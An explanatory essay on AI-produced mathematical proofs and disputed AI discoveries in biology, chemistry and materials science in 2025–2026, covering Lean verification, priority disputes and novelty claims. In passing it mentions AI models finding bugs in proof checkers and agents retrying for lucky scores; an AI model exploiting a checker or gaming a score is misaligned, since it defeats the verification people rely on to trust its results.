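Within a few months of the shadow evaluations, in which agents wrote two papers that nobody wanted to publish, AI settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the most famous one of all. These proofs are the strongest evidence against the view that AI cannot make discoveries. Computers have checked them step by step, so faulty statistics or lenient reviewers cannot explain the results.

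In 2025 mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One team member thought an expert might have got any single result in a few months. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who thought no human deserved credit for the solution, although the model had used difficult mathematics developed by people.

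### Four proofs and what people contributed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it does not: a fluid at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The institute's official wording allows such a force, so this settles the prize problem. OpenAI's staff ran the project like this:

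1. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a counterexample.
2. They also set easier problems. About 100 agents worked for some 50 hours and found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, with no outside force at all.
3. Staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
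4. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, and to verify it.

The agents produced the ideas that staff passed around. But people chose the problem, divided the work and decided where to concentrate it, which is much of what a laboratory head does. This falls somewhere between levels 2 and 3 on King's scale.

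A proof with no outside force followed on 20 November, a stronger result because nothing pushes the fluid towards the breakdown. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, credits it to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who used AI heavily. The pair already knew the subject well, having shown in September that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force. That proof followed a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explained at the time that the strategy adds small, rapid ripples to an existing flow, which amplifies them until they dominate the flow, and then repeats the step with finer ripples.

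The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Alpöge released a proof of it on the same day. The closer the zeros are to the line, the more precisely mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below a number x. In October, an OpenAI proof had ruled out zeros in the outer parts of the region where they could lie, which limits the error in that estimate to roughly x^(7/8), according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹. The Riemann hypothesis reduces the error to roughly x^(1/2), or 10¹².

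In the announcement quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes deciding to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and finding the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Quanta Magazine, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, needed its guide's expertise. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when a member of staff asked it to try, though it did raise the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. That failure seems to support the importance of a guide. But the model may have improved by November, and Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October, after the failed attempt.

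On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent and the determinant, which are sums computed from a square table of numbers and are identical except that some of the determinant's terms have minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

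### Why a dependable check helps so much

In Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules. A language model therefore gets quick feedback when its proof is wrong. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent in which a language model proposes proof steps and Lean checks each one. The agent solved nine open problems left by Erdős.

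A system whose results are checked this way can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. If it produces 4,000 attempted proofs and four are right, a checker that never passes a wrong proof returns only those four. A test that wrongly passes one attempt in 20, the usual tolerance in statistics, returns the four along with about 200 false ones, and someone has to separate them.

Checking proofs also makes it harmless to report only the successes. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems for its October release and reported results on 372. The roughly 3,600 failures cast no doubt on a proof that passes in Lean. If a company tested 4,000 drugs and announced 372 successes, the failures would be good reason to suspect that some of the successes were luck.

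Bisht and colleagues say that a proof assistant answers within seconds, which is true of short proofs but not of the largest ones. When Anthropic translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to check it, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, and volunteers checked it in about a day. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months ago.

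Searching for a proof can be expensive even when checking it is cheap. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) across all the problems they tried in September, which the programmer Simon Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price, went to Navier–Stokes. The October results cost far less, very roughly $100 to $1,000 each by Leech and colleagues' estimate.

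Laboratory results take longer to check than mathematical ones and are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries came where verification is relatively fast, then describes a harder case. In sessions of 24 or 48 hours, Claude designed small proteins meant to bind to 15 target proteins. Two outside companies then made and tested the designs, which takes weeks. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and they covered 14 of the targets. That 27% success rate is impressive, since typical projects succeed with 10–15% of their designs.

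But tests on a sixteenth target gave no usable answer because the target protein clumped together. For another protein, none of 90 designs was confirmed to bind, though one gave a weak, reproducible signal. Lean, by contrast, either accepts a proof or rejects it. Binding is also only a first step towards a drug, which is one reason Zitnik and colleagues call each biomedical test "slow, costly, and partially informative".

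### What a checked proof leaves open

A Lean check establishes only the statement in the code, which may not be the one people care about. Buzzard gives a miswritten version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. For all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3, it states,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would see the mistake at once, but other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

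OpenAI's October release shows how much a reader may still have to check. About 45% of its 722 papers came with Lean code, but for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result, according to Xena. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. The day after the release, it withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. They also found prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the others needed.

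Alpöge's proof passed much stricter tests. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers compared the theorem with the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of those checkers have been formally proven not to accept a false proof. The extra checking was reasonable because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the verified checkers, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

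A proof can also be correct without being new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. The site listed a problem as open when Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Finding those papers was useful, much like Swanson's work on fish oil, but the people who wrote them had already solved the problems. A problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis would not have an overlooked proof, but some of the less famous October results could still turn out to have one.

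### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

A Lean check cannot show where the ideas in a proof came from. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year on fluid equations with the help of language models, making slow progress until they proved their Euler result on 15 August. OpenAI says it started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. Both sides announced their results a week later. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge held back another result, on a variant of Navier–Stokes, because its Lean check had not finished.

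Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had taken up the problem only after news of the pair's work reached it. He was also suspicious because OpenAI's agents had solved the version with an outside force, an approach he believed almost nobody else was pursuing. He had kept drafts in Codex and asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them, though he says he does not know. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises a broader question of trust, since researchers need to know whether they can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

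OpenAI replies that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It gave the agents every version of the problem, and notes that its Euler result has no outside force, while the pair's does. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI also denied that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the preceding two months, which include the August breakthrough, could have influenced the model.

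OpenAI's account of its prompts addresses part of the complaint, and the company says it offered to show the prompts to the pair. The training data matters more, but outsiders cannot inspect it. The rumour seems to have been wrong, but it probably helped too, because it persuaded a company to spend millions of dollars on problems it might otherwise have left alone. Even if all of Buckmaster's suspicions were correct, the agents would still have had to get from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes, which the pair had not yet done.

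The companies also disagree about whose name belongs on such work. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans, but Quanta Magazine reports that they disagree about how to divide the jobs an author used to do. Levy proposes that each author answer only for their own contribution, but this would be hard to apply to a 17-million-line proof whose ideas nobody has yet fully explained.

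### Whether the success will spread

Advocates of AI scientists can fairly say that the sceptics were wrong about mathematics. Williams reports that shortly before the Riemann proof, skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Clay problem by the end of the year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including research on AI itself. But Williams also considers the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

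Critics can point out that people posed all of these problems, often long ago, so the proofs are little evidence of whether AI can choose a good question. But Channing and Ghosh's description of company systems as mostly searching and summarising papers no longer fits the best of them. Tao (2026) made a more interesting criticism five days before OpenAI's announcement, warning that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already model fluids well without a theorem, so much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would have to invent to solve it. So far, AI-written proofs have led to further work quite quickly. For instance, four other papers in the October release cite its partial result on the zeta function. It is harder to say whether people learn as much from such proofs as from their own.

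Those who want AI as a co-pilot can count Alpöge's work with Claude as a success, though the October release weakens the claim that an expert has to steer. Bisht and colleagues had already exempted mathematics from their argument. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The contrast between these proofs and the rejected papers fits that description.

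Fast checking explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI's agents also had a program to score every attempt, but they found little new and kept retrying for lucky scores. Rerunning a faulty proof in Lean, by contrast, gives the same error every time.

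## Disputed discoveries in biology, chemistry and materials

Biologists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for determining whether an unusual stretch of DNA is new or what it does. When a company announces an AI discovery in biology, chemistry or materials science, other scientists have to compare it with what is already known, including unpublished work, and then wait for experiments.

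### Repeats beside a viral enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" it, with only high-level direction from scientists. The company likened the system to CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing. Amodei went further, calling it a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

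The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Next to its gene are a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, in units about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the company's claim to novelty covers only the array and the partner. The search went like this, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*:

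1. Staff gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.
2. One agent planned and ran each task and another reviewed it. Agents opened new tasks as they went.
3. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme and scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes.
4. One agent was looking through the sequence around one of the stranger enzymes when it noted repeats that were visible "by eye". It worked out how many there were, checked whether any known system had the same layout and looked for earlier papers.
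5. After 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents had filed 19 reports for people to review.

A biologist who spent ten minutes on each of the 3,564 families would need about 15 working weeks. The agents used 215.6 million tokens, about 1/600 as many as OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say they think language models can take over some of the work experts do when searching sequence databases. They explain that biologists usually search these databases with programs that sort sequences by a preset list of features. The programs miss any oddity that isn't on the list, so an expert has to look through the results, and experts cannot keep up with databases that double every four years. The researchers also traced the agent's recognition of the repeats to signals inside the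 model that respond to repeated DNA.

This is a reasonable case, but it lacks a comparison. Programs that find repeated DNA have existed since the 1990s, and running one on the DNA around all 200,000 clusters would show whether a search for repeats is enough to make ART stand out. If it is, the agent's contribution was to look for repeats without being told to, which is useful but less impressive.

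The laboratory evidence is thin so far. Anthropic's scientists found that an infecting phage copies the array into separate short RNAs. In published measurements on a phage that attacks *Staphylococcus* bacteria, up to 8% of the viral RNA came from the array a quarter of an hour into the infection, so the short RNAs probably have a function. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody has edited a gene with ART.

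### Whether finding the pattern is the easy part

The announcement angered some biologists. James O'Donnell describes the usual process in MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), the Japanese edition of an English article. A scientist searching millions of DNA sequences may find a strange one that encodes an interesting enzyme. Someone then has to work out what the enzyme does, and eventually how to make it do something useful. Claude's agents had found a pattern around a known enzyme, which is an early step in this process.

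According to *Media Monitor* (2026), an English digest of O'Donnell's article, the biologist Lucas Harrington objected in a viral post that spotting an odd group of genes and repeats tends to be easy, and that the real discovery lies in working out its function. The chair and chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

The history of CRISPR mostly supports Harrington. Japanese researchers reported its odd repeats in 1987, but only in 2007 did an experiment show that they help bacteria resist phages, and biologists turned the system into a programmable tool in 2012. ART is at the 1987 stage, and most odd repeats will never lead to anything so useful. Still, historians of CRISPR credit the people who noticed the repeats. Such repeats are much harder to notice when the right stretch of DNA is one of 200,000 than when it is already on the screen.

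Other scientists were divided, though less than the headlines suggest. In comments quoted by Recul, the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing" and worth following up. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents had made a real advance by judging for themselves what mattered in the data, but said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) is more favourable, calling the work a major advance because the AI did most of it alone.

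How much the system did alone depends on where the project is taken to start. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". The experts' main contribution was the one-sentence brief, which took a lot of judgement. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases knowing that in bacteria these enzymes often work with a partner protein and RNAs encoded next to them, and that several biotechnologies are based on them. The agents then ran the database search with no further help, which puts the search at about level 3 on King's scale. The project as a whole ranks lower because people also did the laboratory work.

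### Mestre's claim to have found it first

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times. Mestre had used Claude heavily while finishing a doctorate, and kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private account.

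Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations with Claude. *Media Monitor* reports that the company denies this and that Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway. He is more careful than some of the coverage. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied far more on earlier knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

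Mestre's statement raises questions about priority and copying. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, and Anthropic released its preprint while Mestre's work was still unpublished. If his drafts describe the same array and partner gene, Anthropic's claim that Claude was apparently the first to notice them is wrong, though Claude could still have found them independently. Two independent findings would also make it more likely that the pattern is real.

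Whether the model copied Mestre's work is harder to settle. The session transcripts show an agent recognising the repeats in raw DNA, and the signals that Yoon and colleagues found inside the model support this reading. But the model could have picked up a hint about which enzymes to examine more closely and still have noticed the repeats independently. Outsiders cannot search the training data for Mestre's drafts, just as they could not check Buckmaster's suspicions about Navier–Stokes. If Mestre published dated drafts, they could at least compare the findings. Anthropic could help by saying exactly how it handled data from his account.

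Anthropic posted the preprint on bioRxiv on 11 October. At the time of Recul's account five days later, the preprint had not passed peer review, and outsiders still could not compare it with Mestre's work.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In the most famous earlier case, Google's co-scientist appeared to solve in two days a problem that had taken José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London about ten years. They study pieces of DNA that live inside bacteria and move between them in parts borrowed from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some of the pieces of DNA the team studies, called cf-PICIs, make their own heads but no tails. The researchers wanted to know how identical cf-PICIs had got into many different species, since a given tail fits only a few kinds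 of bacteria.

Penadés's group had found, but not yet published, that cf-PICIs take tails from several kinds of phage, and that each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria. In early 2025, the group tested Google's co-scientist by describing the puzzle and asking for explanations. The system ranked the group's answer first among its five main hypotheses. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

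*New Scientist* then reported that the co-scientist's background material had included part of the answer, a 2023 paper in which the same group showed that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers believed that a cf-PICI could only use tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had already been published in different papers, and credited the system with putting them together.

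So the system had most of the answer, and perhaps succeeded because it was not limited by the researchers' mistaken assumption. That is still useful, since a colleague who ignores a wrong assumption can save a group years. Swanson did the same with fish oil, though the papers he connected were less closely related. The achievement is much smaller than the headlines implied, because the two days were spent guessing a mechanism and the ten years establishing it. The group had also spent years learning enough to ask such a precise question.

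The group published its experiments in *Cell* in 2025, along with a separate paper about the AI test. It reported that some of the system's other hypotheses had led to new lines of research in its laboratories. These hypotheses deserve more attention than the famous one, because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

A good way to test an AI is to ask it a question whose answer is unpublished, as Kirgis and colleagues recognised when they designed their shadow evaluations. Testers have to check how much of the answer the published literature already contains, including their own earlier papers.

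### Old drugs for new diseases

Much of the medical evidence for AI scientists comes from proposals to use existing drugs for diseases they do not yet treat. Claims of novelty are especially hard to judge in these cases, because the drug, the disease and the biological link between them may all be known already, with only the exact combination being new.

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced in May 2025 that its system Robin had found a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells that support the retina to clear away debris (phagocytosis). People tested its suggestions in cultured cells, including Y-27632, a compound that blocks ROCK enzymes. According to Thakur, the gene measurements that Robin recommended next showed increased activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that moves fats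 out of cells. Robin's two later candidates were ripasudil and KL001, and later measurements showed that ripasudil also raised *ABCA1* activity.

FutureHouse's original paper called Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new drug candidate in this kind of loop with a laboratory. The word "autonomously" is open to objection, because people grew the cells and ran the experiments. The paper also said that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration.

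That claim may well be true, but it is narrow. Ripasudil is a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan have prescribed for glaucoma since 2014. A 2015 study in *Cell Reports* by Souska Zandi and others had already linked ROCK to macular degeneration, but through immune cells. Once Y-27632 worked, many pharmacologists would have next tried an approved drug that blocks the same enzymes. KL001 is a less obvious suggestion, because it acts on proteins of the body's internal clock.

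*Nature* published the Robin study in May 2026, but its results come from cells in a dish. The change in *ABCA1* is a clue to how the drug works, though it doesn't prove the mechanism. Nobody has shown that ripasudil slows vision loss in patients with the disease.

Google's co-scientist proposed compounds for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and researchers tested some of them on four types of leukaemia cell. One of them, KIRA6, was most active against one type and weaker against two others. In a separate study, researchers tested 25 drugs on miniature lab-grown livers, and two of the three that the co-scientist had recommended significantly reduced scarring. But a specialist told *New Scientist* that the drugs the co-scientist had proposed were already well known to reduce liver scarring, and saw nothing new in the result.

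The suggestions can still be good. A drug that doctors already prescribe has a known safety record, and an unsurprising idea is more likely to work than a wild one. But these same features usually make a suggestion less original, which is a problem when it is also presented as evidence of originality.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

The same argument arose earlier in materials science. On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published a Google DeepMind paper about a neural network called GNoME and a paper about a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab, from a team led by Gerbrand Ceder of the University of California, Berkeley.

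GNoME was used to search for stable crystals, meaning those that would not release energy by turning into a mixture of other compounds. It predicts a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. Software proposed huge numbers of crystals, many by swapping elements in known ones. GNoME selected the promising ones, and a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checked them and supplied more training data.

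Suppose A₂B has an energy of −1.20 units per atom, measured relative to the pure elements. Two units of a proposed crystal AB contain the same atoms as one unit of A₂B plus one atom of B, and this mixture has an average energy of

(3 × −1.20 + 1 × 0) / 4 = −0.90

If AB has an energy of −1.00, its energy is lower than the mixture's, so it counts as stable. If somebody then finds AB₂, with an energy of −1.10, AB no longer counts as stable, because equal amounts of A₂B and AB₂ have the same composition as AB and a lower average energy, −1.15. Stability in this sense always depends on which competing materials are known.

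GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable by comparison with previously known compounds. About 381,000 remained stable when compared with one another as well. Google DeepMind presented these as new materials and compared them to almost 800 years' worth of knowledge. Experimenters elsewhere had independently made 736 of them.

In a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the compounds proposed by GNoME. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements that are too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials", a word they would keep for substances with some demonstrated use.

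Google DeepMind said it stood by the paper and pointed to the 736 structures that other scientists had made. Those show that the list contains real compounds, but they do not give a success rate, because nobody chose a set of entries in advance and tried to make them all.

Channing and Ghosh cite GNoME as a success of AI for science, which is surprising given how wary they are of inflated claims. The example fits their distinction between searching and choosing, because GNoME was very good at the search, but chemists still have to work out which of the 381,000 entries are worth a month of laboratory work.

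### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Over 17 days, the A-Lab tried to make 58 predicted compounds from computed databases. Software trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and the temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction, in which crystals scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on where the atoms sit. Machine-learning models interpreted the pattern. If less than half of the product was the intended compound, another program proposed a new recipe.

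The team reported 41 new compounds, a success rate of 71%. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of them, and the program that learned from failures produced only six.

In 2024, a group including the chemists Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London published a re-examination of the A-Lab's results in *PRX Energy*. They reviewed 43 products and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They thought the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than predicted.

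The computed databases contain ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In a real furnace, two similar metals often share positions at random. Shuffling lowers a crystal's free energy, and for an even mixture of two metals the reduction per shared position is

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At 1,200 kelvin, a typical furnace temperature, this is about 0.07 electronvolts, which is enough to outweigh a small energy advantage of the ordered crystal. The product is then a disordered compound that chemists may have known for decades. Its X-ray pattern shares its strongest peaks with that of the predicted compound and lacks only some weaker ones, so a program that expects the ordered version can easily accept it.

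Ceder defended the work, saying its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, but acknowledged that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. The defence is fair for the robots, which ran for more than two weeks and often combined the right elements in the right proportions. But the paper's headline number was a count of new compounds, which depended on the X-ray analysis, the weakest part of the system. Without a dependable way to recognise failure, an autonomous laboratory will report its mistakes as discoveries and learn the wrong lessons from them.

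Adam made the same type of mistake about glutaminase. In both cases the system could not consider the explanation that turned out to matter, and people who knew the field spotted it afterwards.

### Claude's protein binders

Claude's protein designs of August 2026 deserve more credit than any of these cases. Outside companies did the tests, and Anthropic reported the failures as well as the 354 binders. One of the testers, Adaptyv, runs an automated laboratory that makes proteins from their sequences and measures whether they bind. Adaptyv and Anthropic released the sequences and measurements on Proteinbase, an open platform, so others can check them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that Anthropic reported the results itself, but this matters less when the raw data are public.

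People chose the 15 target proteins and wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on protein design. After that they approved access requests, kept the machines running and ordered the finished designs. Using publicly available models that design proteins and predict their shapes, Claude chose where on each target a protein should attach, generated and improved candidates, and decided which ones to send for testing. Anthropic's evidence is therefore about how well Claude can operate other people's tools, a job that usually takes an expert days or weeks.

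| Set-up | Time | Computing power, in hours on one Nvidia H100 chip | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 48 hours | Up to 12,500 in total | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 48 hours | Up to 12,500 in total | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, separate sessions for each target | 24 hours per session | Up to 2,500 per target | 35.1% |

Extra computing power may explain part of the improvement in the last row, which Anthropic attributes to concentrating on one target at a time. The combined sessions covered at least 13 targets, so they had fewer than 1,000 chip-hours for each, well under half of what the separate sessions could use. The two kinds of session also covered slightly different targets.

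Adaptyv had earlier run a public competition to design binders for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, and 3.7% of entries worked, or about nine out of 245. Mythos Preview's success rate was 40%, which would be 12 out of 30 designs, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the competition's winner. For TNFα, an inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks, Opus 4.8 succeeded but the stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

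Competition entrants differ in skill and may have had far less computing power than Claude. The 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical is an average over past projects on Proteinbase, which had different targets and sometimes used older tools. A better comparison would give an experienced designer the same models, chips and deadline, and also run a simple script that applies the models in a fixed order. The difference between Claude and the script would show what Claude's judgement adds.

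Most of the targets are standard benchmarks, so earlier successful designs were available to Claude online or in its training data. To address this, Anthropic included two targets from Adaptyv's most recent competitions and required Claude to check that its designs were original. A copied protein would also be fairly easy to detect, because comparing two sequences letter by letter is much easier than comparing two ideas, as in Mestre's case.

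This makes the binders a strong engineering result. They revealed nothing new about how proteins work, and Anthropic did not claim that they had. Nobody has had to retract or reinterpret the claim, in large part because it was modest.

### When a candidate counts as a discovery

Several of these disputes would have been smaller if the announcement had described a candidate rather than a discovery. *Media Monitor* reports O'Donnell's argument that AI companies present their systems as discoverers, whereas scientists usually see a new instrument, such as a microscope, as a tool people use to make discoveries. O'Donnell thinks that reducing 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying is legitimate scientific work, and that it is remarkable for a general-purpose chatbot to do it. But when people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, they judge the result as either a breakthrough or a failure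 and overlook useful work that is neither.

The same few questions come up in each case, and the answers are rarely a simple yes or no.

| Case | Who chose the problem | What people already knew | What was missing at the time of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Anthropic's biologists | The enzyme, and perhaps the whole pattern in Mestre's unpublished work | The function |
| Phage tails | Penadés's group | The theft of tails, and the full answer privately | Nothing, since the group had already done the experiments |
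| Ripasudil | FutureHouse's researchers | The drug, and a link between ROCK and the disease | Any test in patients |
| GNoME | Google DeepMind's researchers | Many close relatives of the crystals | Samples of most of the crystals |
| A-Lab | Ceder's team | Probably most of the compounds, in disordered form | A reliable identification of the products |
| Protein binders | Anthropic's staff | The targets and the design tools | Further tests to confirm the measurements |

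People chose the problem every time, as they did for the mathematical proofs. But a famous conjecture has a public record of who has tried it and what would count as an answer, while a problem such as "find new reverse transcriptase systems" does not. Each claim therefore needs a search for prior work, which may be in a thesis, an old patent or a colleague's notebook. Agents can do part of this search. The agent that found ART did search the literature, but it could not have found Mestre's unpublished work.

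Harrington suggests setting the bar for discovery high now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism. This would keep the word "discovery" meaningful, but it would hold AI to a higher standard than people. Biologists credited the discoverers of CRISPR's repeats even though they didn't know what the repeats were for. It would be fairer to apply the same standard to AI and, unless Mestre's work turns out to predate it, call ART a newly reported genetic system of unknown function. That description would probably have provoked less anger, but it would also have drawn less attention to Anthropic's new laboratory.

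RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) asks whether language models show intelligence or just draw on existing knowledge. The phage case shows why this is a poor test of discovery, since human scientists also combine published findings, and Penadés's group could have made the same connection from its own papers. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman reject the view that a discoverer must have special mental abilities, such as awareness of its own thinking or a general understanding of the field. They think credit should depend on dealing successfully with a gap in what people know.

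On that view, an AI can in principle make a discovery whatever goes on inside it, and the remaining questions are whether a gap existed and whether the AI closed it. The co-scientist reached an answer that was missing from the literature, though Penadés's laboratory already had it. ART leaves a larger gap, because Anthropic's agents pointed to an enzyme, a partner and a set of RNAs that may work together, but somebody still has to find out what they do for the virus. Zitnik suggests that AI should keep a record during such work, linking each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it. Biologists could later use that record to see how much of the explanation came from Claude and how much from the laboratory researchers.

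## Whether the narrative harms science

Critics say the AI scientist narrative misdirects money, attention and careers across science. Disputes over who discovered what, by contrast, mostly affect the people involved. Channing and Ghosh say the narrative leads to a "misallocation of resources". In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth criticizes companies, funders and policymakers for treating AI as "a magic accelerant".

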